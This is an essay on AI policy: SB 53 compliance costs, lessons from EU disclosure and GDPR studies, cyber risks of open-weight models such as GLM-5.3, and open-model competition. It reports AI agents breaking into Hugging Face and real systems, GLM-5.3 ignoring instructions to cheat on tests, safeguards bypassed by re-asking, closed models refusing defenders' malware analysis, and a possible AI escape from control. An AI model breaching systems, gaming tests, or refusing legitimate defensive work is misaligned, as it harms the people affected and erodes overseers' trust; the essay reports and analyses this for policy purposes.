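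An official estimate quoted in AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US* includes wages that can be used to convert these hours into dollars. At its blended rate of $56.40 an hour, the highest first-year figure comes to about $158,000, or about $283,000 if lawyers did all the work at $100.61 an hour. Outside lawyers and AI engineers cost much more, but even at $500 an hour the total would be $1.4 million. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* puts the cost of training a model with 10^26 operations at around $100 million, so a year's compliance at that rate would add about 1.4 percent. These figures exclude the computing power used for safety tests.

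The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) estimated that compliance would cost between 0.07 and 1.34 percent of the total investment in a general-purpose model trained with 10^24 to 10^26 operations. For a $100 million model, that is $70,000 to $1.34 million. The Future Society used the European Parliament's draft, which was stricter than the alternatives then under negotiation, and made assumptions it considered very conservative. But it was also recommending stronger rules, so it had a reason to welcome a low figure.

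The much higher figures people quote are often for a different part of the EU's law. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites a 2021 estimate that compliance could account for up to 17 percent of the cost of an AI system. According to *How to Comply With the EU’s AI Act*, Germany's Federal Statistical Office put the cost for a "high-risk" system at roughly $600,000 initially and $100,000 a year after that. High-risk systems do particular jobs, and a small company might well build one. The initial cost could keep such a company out of the market, but would barely affect a company training a frontier model.

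Nobody seems to have published a comparable estimate for SB 53, and no study appears to have measured whether SB 53, the RAISE Act or the EU's AI Act has kept new AI companies out of the market. It would be too early to tell from the state laws anyway. The American Innovators Network's *Protect New York’s Tech Economy*, a campaign against the RAISE Act, warned that the act would "crush small startups". That now looks very unlikely, because the act's main duties begin at $500 million in revenue.

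### OpenAI's change of position

In August 2025, weeks before Newsom signed SB 53, OpenAI (2025) urged him to shield startups from rules written with the largest developers in mind. "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot," it wrote. It also asked California to treat frontier developers as complying with state rules if they had made a safety agreement with a federal agency or signed the EU's code of practice. OpenAI had done both, so the proposal would have spared it work too.

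A year later, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to make the law stricter. It wanted developers to monitor frontier models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another organisation's security, as Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reported. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development. According to The Next Web, OpenAI supported SB 53 only after Newsom signed it.

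Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, which specialises in AI control systems, told Fortune that such requirements could create a regulatory "moat" around established companies. He said smaller developers would need to pay for more staff, technology and internal committees, which would slow them down, but added that the protections might also be necessary. Quiroz-Gutierrez also quoted OpenAI's admission that its own new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

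Whether the new duties would protect OpenAI from competition depends mainly on who has to comply. If they applied only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, a startup wouldn't have to pay for compliance until it was already a substantial company. OpenAI would still have an advantage over its large rivals, because it has already built much of the monitoring that they would have to buy or develop. But OpenAI would have to keep paying for the computing power that monitoring uses, and would pay more as it ran more agents.

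In September 2026, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer called for compulsory national rules for a "handful of well-resourced laboratories", but not for startups or researchers far from the frontier (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). Lehane warned against entrenching incumbents and using safety rules to restrict open-weight models. OpenAI's position on small companies had therefore changed little since 2025, but it had come to accept far more regulation of large ones. Lehane also endorsed four Californian bills, including one on standards for AI auditors, and acknowledged that OpenAI had earlier declined to endorse some of them.

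Critics have reason to be suspicious of the timing. Miles Brundage, who used to run policy research at OpenAI, pointed out that less than a year earlier, some of the companies now asking for regulation were trying to overturn most state AI laws. But a self-interested company can still propose a good rule, and legislators can limit the damage to competition by keeping the exemption for small developers.

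### When European companies had to publish their accounts

Better evidence on who loses from compulsory disclosure comes from financial reporting. EU rules require limited-liability companies to publish their accounts even if they aren't listed on a stock exchange. Each country can let smaller companies publish much less, often just a shortened balance sheet, and the size thresholds differ between countries. Breuer and colleagues used these differences to study innovation in up to 26 countries between 2000 and 2018.

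For each industry, Breuer and colleagues took the distribution of company sizes across Europe and calculated what share would have to report under each country's thresholds. If 30 percent of Europe's furniture makers were above one country's threshold and 50 percent were above another's, the difference would be 20 percentage points, regardless of the actual size of the furniture makers in those two countries. They used this measure instead of the number of companies that had to report in each country because a new technology could make companies grow and push more of them over the threshold. The reporting rule might then appear to have caused innovation that came first.

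Requiring an additional 10 percent of an industry's companies to report was associated with a 5 percent fall in the share of companies that innovated, for example from 40 percent to 38 percent. The average company spent less on innovation, but the industry's total spending didn't fall, because a few companies, mostly larger ones, spent more.

Germany provided a second test. Before 2007, at most 10 percent of its limited-liability companies followed the reporting rules, but more than 90 percent did once the government began to enforce them. Innovation fell in the local markets where the reform affected more companies. Total spending on innovation also fell there, mainly in niche markets with only one or two companies.

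The exempt companies in the European comparison still had to prepare full accounts but didn't have to publish them, so paperwork doesn't explain these results. Breuer and colleagues think the harm came mainly from letting competitors see which markets were profitable. In a survey they cite, 48 percent of private European companies said they had downloaded a competitor's accounts.

This suggests that the content of a disclosure can matter more than the cost of preparing it. A safety framework reveals little about where a company makes its money, so SB 53 should discourage innovation less than the European rules did. A law that made a startup describe its training data or methods in detail could do much more harm.

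SB 53 also reverses the European arrangement, in which the largest companies always had to publish and the rules differed mainly in how many smaller ones had to as well. In California, large developers publish information that small ones can read. Breuer and colleagues found that disclosure hurt the companies that had to report but helped others that could learn from them, a pattern that might favour small developers in California. However, they can't tell whether large European companies gained because of how the rules worked or because large companies are generally better at exploiting what others reveal.

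### Evidence from data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, restricts how companies use personal data. Critics of AI regulation often cite it as a law that helped Google and Facebook. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) tested this by repeatedly visiting more than 27,000 websites during 2018 while appearing to be in France. They recorded which outside suppliers each site used for services such as advertising and audience measurement.

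A week after the law took effect, websites' use of these suppliers had fallen by 15 percent. Sites were more likely to keep the biggest ones, so the market became 17 percent more concentrated, mostly to the benefit of Google and Facebook. By the end of the year, overall supplier use and market concentration had returned to their earlier levels, but advertising was still 6.3 percent more concentrated.

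The recovery doesn't prove that the law's effects had worn off. The use of suppliers had been growing for years, and Johnson and colleagues had no clean comparison group to show what would have happened without the law. Regulators also issued few fines in 2018, so websites may have decided it was safe to return to their earlier practices.

The reported effect on mobile apps was much larger. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the rate of new releases fell by 47.2 percent. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had developed.

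The survey is good evidence that the law drove some apps out, but the law probably didn't cause all the disappearances. Google was clearing outdated and low-quality apps from its store at around the same time, and there was no comparable collapse in Apple's store. The law also applied to any app that used Europeans' personal data, wherever the developer was based, which made it hard to find unaffected apps for comparison.

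The GDPR differs from SB 53 in two ways. It limited what companies could do with data that many relied on for advertising revenue, so it could reduce their income as well as raise their costs. SB 53 lets a developer train and sell the same model as before. The GDPR also applied to tiny app developers, whereas SB 53's main duties apply to only a handful of very large companies. The GDPR is a closer comparison for the EU's AI Act, which sets no minimum revenue for the developers it covers, and for any state law without an exemption for small companies.

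When websites chose which suppliers to keep, they tended to favour the big ones, perhaps because these offered better products or seemed legally safer. This finding may apply more directly to AI, because a bank that needs a model might also choose a large developer with a published safety framework over an exempt startup without one.

### How disclosure can help newcomers

Disclosure can also help a newcomer, because a buyer who can't compare products is likely to choose a familiar name. If every developer ran the same tests and published the results, a little-known company could show that its model was as safe and reliable as OpenAI's. Perault accepts that more information about closed models could help people choose between them, but he wants to keep compulsory disclosures short.

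Investors benefit from better information too. Breuer and colleagues found that reporting rules made it easier for companies to get finance. But for the mostly private companies they studied, this benefit was smaller than what they lost by revealing their business to competitors.

Some smaller AI companies, such as Writer and AI21 Labs, voluntarily disclose a lot, seemingly to attract customers. But customers can only compare them with Google or OpenAI if the larger companies publish the same information, so a rule that applied only to large developers could still help their smaller competitors. The rule would have to specify common tests and a common format, which SB 53 doesn't do.

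Published safety frameworks also make compliance cheaper for companies that come later. A startup approaching $500 million in revenue can read how a dozen larger developers assess their models and adapt the best procedures instead of inventing its own, though it could just as easily copy the weakest framework the law allows.

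## How do openly released models affect safety?

A developer can comply fully with SB 53 and then publish its model's weights, giving up nearly all control over what people do with the model. SB 53 requires the developer to explain the risks of that decision, but the effects of release depend on who downloads the model and what they could have done without it.

### What a developer gives up

A developer that releases a model's weights can no longer screen requests, shut out people who misuse the model or withdraw it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that the developer also loses the ability to improve its safeguards when someone gets around them, and that all these losses are permanent. Developers can still train the model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who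 has the weights can often undo that with further training. AISI's testers rarely needed further training to get around refusals. When the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, they got past this by asking again a few times.

A developer can still filter requests on its own website, though it can't filter those sent to copies running elsewhere. Hosting companies could do some of the filtering, because the largest open models need specialised hardware that many people have to rent. But a customer who rents a bare machine and installs the model on it would avoid most of this filtering.

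Monitoring can also deter misuse. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that the risk of revealing their techniques and targets to the developer held back many hackers who used closed models. He thinks they no longer have to worry about this because GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, can carry out long tasks by itself.

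Some people misuse closed models despite the monitoring. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including scams, surveillance, cyberattacks and biological misuse. Anthropic could stop these operations, learn from them and pass information to the authorities. Nobody can do the same for a model running on a criminal's own computer.

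### Estimating marginal risk

Suppose criminals break into 50 hospitals a year with existing tools and would break into 80 with a new open model. The model's marginal risk is the 30 additional break-ins, even if the criminals use it for all 80. If hospitals also use the model to fix security flaws, and this prevents 10 break-ins, the net increase is 20.

Nobody has precise figures for how much risk openly released models add. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed six steps for assessing it. An analyst names a specific threat, establishes how large it is without open models, and checks how well existing defences cope. The analyst then looks for evidence of what open models add, considers how easily new defences could deal with it, and states the assumptions. When Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to the research of the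 time, they found too little evidence to say how much risk open models added.

Researchers can get evidence from randomised trials. They give one group of novices existing tools and another group the same tools plus the model, then compare how many in each group complete a harmless task that resembles part of an attack. This measures the added help directly, but it is slow and expensive, and success at the harmless task may not carry over to a real attack. In cybersecurity, researchers mostly compare models' scores on hacking tests instead. This is quicker, but it measures what a model can do, which is only one factor in how much harm people do with it.

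The answer also depends on what attackers are assumed to have already. An open model may help them a lot compared with a search engine, less compared with last month's open model, and almost not at all if they have stolen access to a better closed model. Comparing each model only with its predecessor can hide the cumulative increase in risk. If five releases in a row each raise attackers' success rate by 10 percent, the rate rises by 61 percent in total, although each developer can truthfully claim to have added little.

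Something like this may have happened in the summer of 2026. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model turns software flaws into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, ahead of GLM-5.2, the previous leader among open models. In August, Z.ai reported 54.4 percent for its next model, GLM-5.3, according to the Reuters journalists Baptista and Chen. The two scores come from different testers, so the exact difference means little. Anyone judging GLM-5.3 should probably compare it with what attackers had in the spring as well as with Kimi K3.

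### How far behind are open models?

AISI estimates that the best open models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in hacking ability. It measures the lag by finding an older closed model that does about as well as an open one and counting the months between their releases.

It used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from some that a data analyst might manage to others that need an expert. Each model got five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier. In the second kind, the model had to carry out a whole attack in a simulated network. One of these networks, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older.

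In 2025 AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months, so the gap seems to have narrowed. AISI trusts the results from short tasks more than those from simulated networks, because it has only a few such networks and they lack the active defenders and security tools of a well-protected company. The estimate covers only cybersecurity, and it probably slightly overstates the gap because AISI didn't try hard to get the best out of the open models.

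Other researchers have reached similar estimates using other methods. CAISI also found GLM-5.2 about level with Opus 4.6. The Decoder reported that Lyptus Research, which measures how long hacking tasks would take a human and whether models can do them, put open models 5.7 months behind. Lyptus also found that the length of the tasks the best models can complete has been doubling every 5.7 months, so an open model can handle tasks about half as long as the best closed model can. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used an index of many cybersecurity benchmarks compiled by the research group Epoch AI and placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. For general ability, Epoch AI calculates an average lag of four months since January 2026.

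These figures all measure how long ago closed models could do what open models can do today. A hospital wants to know how soon criminals will have what the best closed model can do now. *How far behind are open models?* explains that these two lags can differ. The second will be longer if closed models have just made an unusual jump, as they did in April 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Epoch AI puts that model about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability. If the trend holds and open models stay six to seven months behind it, they would match Mythos Preview only in May or June 2027, more than a year after Anthropic announced it. This is a crude extrapolation, and Anthropic thinks that comparable open models have already arrived.

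### The argument over GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 and presented it as a tool for finding flaws in software. The model scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known vulnerabilities, slightly ahead of the best American models. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai at first limited access to selected security partners in controlled environments. Z.ai published the weights about two weeks later.

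Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported Anthropic's own tests of GLM-5.3 in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, published on 29 September. They found that the model could build complete attacks without human help, as Mythos Preview can, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. They concluded that the release significantly increased what malicious hackers could do, but accepted that it could also help defenders.

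Anthropic has an obvious commercial interest in this conclusion, because it sells closed models and its report compares the safeguards of GLM-5.3, a much cheaper rival, unfavourably with Anthropic's own. But others have confirmed much of what the report found. On 17 September, CAISI had already judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open model for cyberattacks. Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026). Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that when the security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 realistic attack scenarios, the model refused none of them and completed three at least once, Irregular's best result for an open model.

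The bypass rates are less important than they look, because someone who has the weights can remove the safeguards. Even a rate of zero would have reassured people only about casual users. The rates do suggest that bypassing the safeguards takes very little skill.

The claim that GLM-5.3 is in the same class as Mythos is more doubtful. On Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 is well behind Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, at turning flaws into attacks. Baptista and Chen reported that GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack-development tasks in six hours, compared with 247 for Mythos 5. On Barry's estimate, GLM-5.3 would be level with closed models from early 2026, which predate Mythos Preview.

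Irregular also found that some high scores may partly reflect what a model remembers from training. When it hid flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them, remembered code contributed to roughly 80 percent of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original code can notice what has changed without understanding why the change is dangerous. CyberGym uses known vulnerabilities, so memory might inflate scores there as well. Irregular has seen closed models rely on memory too, so this doesn't by itself show that GLM-5.3 is further behind them than its scores suggest.

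GLM-5.3 therefore probably doesn't equal the best closed models, but it could still be used to cause harm. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Z.ai decided the model's skill at finding and exploiting flaws warranted safety tests before it released the weights. However far GLM-5.3 is behind Mythos, a criminal with no access to Mythos benefits to the extent that GLM-5.3 is better than the tools he had in July.

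### Recorded misuse

On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI. Martin (2026) explains in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that attackers have combined software designed for testing a company's defences with cheap open models, or with access to closed models bought from illegal resellers. One such program, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

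The NCSC hasn't seen these tools do anything new. They exploit old weaknesses, such as a forgotten password or an unprotected connection to a database, and don't give typical attackers any ability they couldn't have had otherwise. But they work faster, search more thoroughly and cost less. They are also noisy, so defenders can spot them fairly easily for now. The NCSC thinks good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it has seen.

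The low price of open models can also add to their marginal risk, because an attacker who fails can try again on another target. AISI estimated that one long attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so $1,000 would pay for 11, 21 or 840 attempts respectively. The DeepSeek model is considerably worse at these attacks, but if thousands of organisations are poorly secured, an attacker who can afford to try them all will get into many of them.

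It is much harder to tell how many of the autumn's attacks involved open models. The rise began in September, just after Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3, but the attack software was also spreading then, and some attackers were using closed models through resellers. Victims can usually see what an attacker did to their network but can't tell which model the attacker used for each step. In August, researchers at the security company Dream found that hackers had used open-source AI agents against Taiwan's government, Axios reported. "Open-source" could describe the agent software but not the model it ran.

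Anthropic can count the criminals it catches misusing Claude, but nobody can produce a similar count for an open model like GLM-5.3. The lack of a long list of attacks using open models is therefore weak evidence that such attacks are rare.

There is little public evidence that open models have caused harm outside cybersecurity. Nobody has traced an epidemic or a bioterrorist attack to an open model, but such events are too rare for their absence to be very reassuring.

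### What people need the weights for

Some safety research requires more access to a model than a chat window provides. Interpretability researchers, for example, study how models work internally. They record the numbers inside a model as it processes text, change some of them and see how the model's answers change.

Open models let outside researchers study safety problems such as emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad advice can make it malicious in general. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo, Turner and colleagues trained an open Qwen model in this way and found a pattern in its internal activity that went with the bad behaviour. Removing this pattern made the model behave much better, and removing the same pattern also worked on versions they had trained on different bad advice. OpenAI or Anthropic could have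 done this research on their own models, but few others could have checked it.

Companies can also give trusted researchers access to closed models. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, says in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that some providers do this for people studying defence, but that academics who study how models attack find access much harder to get. Attack research is needed because defenders can't prepare for an ability that nobody has measured.

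Open weights also allow outsiders to find faults in the model itself. In some tests, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory, and the model repeatedly did so anyway to get the right answer. A company planning to let GLM-5.3 work unsupervised would want to know that. Irregular could test the exact version that Z.ai had published, and Z.ai couldn't later replace it. Anthropic's report also benefited from this openness. Z.ai can't examine Mythos as thoroughly because Anthropic chooses who may use it.

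For defenders, the clearest benefit of an open model is that it does what they ask. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face's staff turned to a Chinese open model because American closed ones refused to analyse some of the malicious code. Filters often can't distinguish defenders from attackers. An organisation can also run an open model on its own computers, which keeps details of its weaknesses in-house and prevents a supplier from changing or retiring the model during an investigation.

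Low prices help defenders as much as attackers. In *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost*, the security company Semgrep compared how well models find flaws in code. GLM-5.3 found 13.9 percent of them and Claude Opus 4.8 found 14.3 percent. GLM-5.3 raised fewer false alarms and cost $0.15 for each real flaw it found, against $1.04 for Opus. Both missed most of the flaws, so a small company that can afford either model still needs other defences.

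Z.ai claims to have used GLM-5.3 to find 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, including some about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). If developers have fixed most of these, the model may have prevented many attacks before anyone could download it. But Z.ai's figure counts discoveries, and finding a vulnerability doesn't protect anyone until developers fix it.

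### Can developers make open releases safer?

Since people can remove a model's refusals, some researchers have tried to keep models from learning dangerous information in the first place. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues, in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), filtered texts related to biological weapons out of the training data and trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on the rest. They then tried to teach the models this knowledge, with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text. The models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training, and the filtering didn't measurably damage their other abilities.

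Filtering the training data is probably the most promising technique available, but it has an important weakness. O'Brien and colleagues found that their models could still use the removed information when it was supplied in the prompt, so an attacker might get around the filter by connecting a model to a search engine. Their models were also very small by current standards, and a larger one might infer some of what the filter removed.

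Filtering training data seems much less suited to cybersecurity. A developer can leave out most texts about dangerous biological viruses and still have a useful model, because few customers ask about them. But finding a flaw in a program takes much the same knowledge as writing the program well, so removing everything useful to hackers would make the model bad at programming.

Developers can also test the worst that anyone could do with a model before releasing it. OpenAI did this in 2025 before it published the weights of gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes how the company trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as a malicious expert might. The retrained model was still weaker than o3, a closed OpenAI model that fell short of the company's threshold for "high" risk. It scored slightly higher than existing open models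 on some biology tests, but OpenAI thought it didn't advance the frontier substantially.

This was a serious attempt to estimate marginal risk, and a much better test than asking an unmodified model for something harmful and seeing it refuse. But it could only show what OpenAI's staff could achieve with 2025 methods, and people can keep improving an open model for as long as they like. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai made the whole improvement in coding and agentic work from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 by fine-tuning, without training a new model from scratch. Since the weights of GLM-5.2 were public, another well-funded group could have attempted something similar. Test results also depend on how many tokens the model can use. Lyptus Research found that GPT-5.3 Codex could handle hacking tasks of about three hours with two million tokens and more than ten hours with ten million.

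Researchers have also tried to build models that resist tampering regardless of what information they contain. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that none of the current approaches tested in a recent preprint withstood every attack. It also reports that many experts favour staged release, in which a developer keeps a model closed at first and widens access as it grows more confident that the model is safe.

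Z.ai's two-week delay was a short version of staged release. It let selected partners test GLM-5.3, and it shows that at least one Chinese developer thought the model risky enough to wait. But two weeks is hardly enough time to fix the problems such a model finds, and Anthropic easily got past the safeguards that Z.ai finally shipped.

In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) argues that the American government should pay for safer open models instead of banning open models. The government would promise to pay developers, perhaps tens of billions of dollars in total, for models that met set standards of performance and safety. American researchers would share their safety methods with China, much as the United States once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. This would be valuable if Chinese developers adopted the methods. Otherwise,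 it would do little to prevent deliberate misuse, because a criminal could pick whichever capable model had the weakest safeguards. When a more dangerous model of similar ability is available, a safer open model protects people mainly from accidents and casual misuse.

### Are closed models the greater danger?

There is a good case that the gravest present danger lies inside the companies with closed models. These companies have the most capable systems, sometimes for months before outsiders know what they can do, and run them with weakened safeguards to test them. The Hugging Face attack involved closed models, and it was not an isolated lapse. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests over the summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed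 passwords.

If AI systems ever escape human control, the cause seems more likely to be a company's most advanced model than an open model that is six months older. A ban on open weights would not reduce this risk and might increase it, because outside researchers would lose the models they use to study how such failures happen. Thieves who stole a closed model's weights could also remove its safeguards, and the public might never find out that they had the model.

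The counterargument is weaker on deliberate misuse. A company that discovers a dangerous ability in an unreleased model can keep it away from criminals, and Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview. But open models will eventually be able to do what today's closed models can. Someone who thinks an unreleased model is too dangerous for a company to run has even more reason to worry about an equivalent that anyone can download in 2027.

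Opponents of restrictions reply that equivalent models will be available anyway. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall that restricting American developers wouldn't keep capable models from malicious people elsewhere, and he objected to leaving the most powerful systems to a few companies. He is right that an American ban would have a limited effect, since Chinese companies make most of the capable open models. A ban would matter more if China agreed to similar limits or if American developers were about to release something better than the Chinese models.

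### What a few months are worth

The lag gives defenders time to use the best closed models before attackers can download something similar. Anthropic tried to use this time with Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues report that trusted organisations with access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that Linux developers were fixing over a thousand flaws in a month by early November.

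But somebody has to find each flaw, write a fix and persuade people to install it. Suppose that finding and fixing take two months, and that organisations then install the fix after an average delay of *T* months, with the same chance of doing so in each remaining month. If the lag is *L* months, the share protected when attackers catch up is

1 − e^(−(*L* − 2)/*T*).

| Average delay in installing a fix | Protected with a 4-month lag | Protected with a 7-month lag |
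|---|---|---|
| 3 months (a careful company) | 49% | 81% |
| 12 months (a hospital with old equipment) | 15% | 34% |

The delays are invented, but the pattern should hold for similar numbers. Three extra months protect many more organisations, but most of the slow ones remain exposed either way. A two-week wait like Z.ai's would end before the first fix was ready. Installing fixes in three months instead of twelve would help the hospital more than extending the lag from four months to seven.

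The lag also helps only defenders who can use the closed model in the meantime. Anthropic offers Mythos to vetted organisations, which suits large software companies. A small charity benefits indirectly when its suppliers fix their products, but it can't use Mythos to examine its own systems. Many small defenders first get a tool of this kind when an open model is released, on the same day as criminals do. Dave Chismon of the NCSC expects attackers to gain more at first, because automated defences aren't yet reliable enough for organisations to trust.

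Most of the attacks that the NCSC has seen exploit old weaknesses, such as a forgotten password that an organisation could have changed years ago, and extra months of secrecy do not fix these. On 1 December, after two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test AISI has built, the NCSC advised organisations to expose less of their systems to the internet and to install fixes within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. If open models continue to lag by four to seven months, criminals could be downloading models comparable to those two by the middle of 2027.

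## Have openly released models made the market more competitive?

The low prices of open models should make it harder for a few companies to charge what they like for AI. Whether they do depends on which firms are competing. Model makers such as OpenAI, DeepSeek and Mistral compete for users. Other firms use those models to sell coding assistants or customer-service agents, or run other companies' open models for a fee.

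Open models could increase competition among model makers, among firms that build on models, or both. If they are putting pressure on closed model makers, those companies should be losing revenue to them or cutting prices when a good open model appears. For firms that build on models, the signs would be lower costs, more new firms and more freedom to change supplier.

### Quality and price

The company Artificial Analysis tests models from all the main developers and combines the results into an Intelligence Index. Its *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 first at the end of April, with 60 points. The best open models, from the Chinese companies Moonshot AI and Xiaomi, had 54. By 1 September closed models held the top four places and open ones the next four, according to Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026). The best open model was three points behind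 the leader and cost 60 percent as much.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has long campaigned for open technology, but it took the scores from Artificial Analysis. Mozilla also points out that the gap reopens with each round of releases. Anthropic released a stronger closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, in November.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) plotted models' prices against their scores on a difficult science test and picked out those that no other model beat on both. Open models made up most of this group at low and middle prices, while the models at the top end were closed. So buyers who need a fairly good model have many suppliers to choose from, but only a few companies, all selling closed models, offer the very best. Price per token can be misleading, though, since a model that costs half as much per token but needs three times as many tokens costs 50% more per job.

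### Use and revenue

OpenRouter, an online platform, gives software developers access to models from dozens of companies through one connection, so its data allow a direct comparison of the use of open and closed models. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) analyses OpenRouter data from May to September 2025. OpenRouter's own *State of AI 2026* (2026) covers the year to November 2026.

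| Open models' share on OpenRouter | Summer 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 21% | 78% |
| Spending | 4% | Just over 25% |

This is a large change in little over a year. But closed models still account for nearly three-quarters of the revenue with less than a quarter of the tokens, roughly ten times as much revenue per token as open models.

The shift extends beyond OpenRouter. Kitson (2026) reported in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* that in August 2026, open models handled 56 percent of the tokens that went through a similar service run by the software company Vercel.

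Neither platform represents the whole market. Nagle and Yue estimated that OpenRouter handled about 1 percent of the market for models that companies use through a programming interface. Its customers chose a service that makes switching easy, so they are probably more willing than most to try an open model. The figures also overstate open models' share by leaving out ChatGPT subscriptions and large companies' direct contracts with OpenAI or Anthropic. This is partly offset because they also leave out open models that people run on their own machines.

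### Why did buyers pass over cheaper models?

In the summer of 2025, the average price on OpenRouter, weighted by use, was $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open ones. The open models scored about 90 percent as high on a test of graduate-level science questions. Open models took an average of 27 weeks to match the best closed model on that test in the first half of 2024, and 13 weeks a year later. Closed models still accounted for about 80 percent of use.

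Nagle and Yue tested whether price and quality could explain this. They combined OpenRouter's figures for July 2025 with scores from two independent testing sites and fitted an equation of this form:

log(tokens) = *a* × log(price) + *b* × (test scores) + *c* × (open or closed) + error.

The number *c* measures how much less people used open models than closed ones of the same price and quality. Estimates of *c* ranged from −1.0 to −2.1. Because the equation uses logarithms, the reduction in use is 1 − e^*c*, so open models got 63 to 88 percent less use than comparable closed ones. The result was less certain in versions of the equation that let the effect of openness vary with a model's test scores.

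Many popular closed models performed worse and cost more than an open one. Alibaba's Qwen 235B beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on science and coding tests and cost $0.18 per million tokens, compared with $2.00, but people used GPT-4.1 far more. Nagle and Yue simulated what would happen if everyone using a closed model of this kind switched to a better and cheaper open one, and found that average prices would have fallen by about 70 percent. Extrapolated to the whole market, the savings would have been roughly $25 billion in 2025.

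The $25 billion is not necessarily waste. The simulation assumes that buyers care only about price and test scores, but a bank may sensibly pay more for better customer support, and developers can train models to do well on tests. Nagle and Yue suggest that buyers may stay with closed models because of switching costs, trust in familiar brands or reluctance to use foreign models, but their data can't separate these reasons. Nagle told MIT Sloan that companies running open models resemble Red Hat, which sells support for the free Linux operating system and takes responsibility when something breaks. The market for open AI models had fewer mature suppliers of this kind, which may have deterred cautious buyers.

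Later events make some of these explanations look weaker. Open models' share of tokens more than doubled within a year, which would be unlikely if customers had a fixed dislike of Chinese models. OpenRouter attributes the growth to the rise of AI agents and the arrival of open models good enough to run them. An agent rereads its instructions and earlier work at every step, so its average request in October 2026 contained 86,200 tokens, compared with 3,500 for a person's. At that volume, small differences in price per token add up to large sums. In January agents' owners paid more per token than people using models directly, but by November they paid less than a third as much.

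An earlier study of the platform, *State of AI* (2026), found that a model with a 10 percent lower price got only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use. This probably understates how much buyers care about price, because the study compared different models instead of following one model as its price changed, and expensive models tend to be better.

### Did open models bring prices down?

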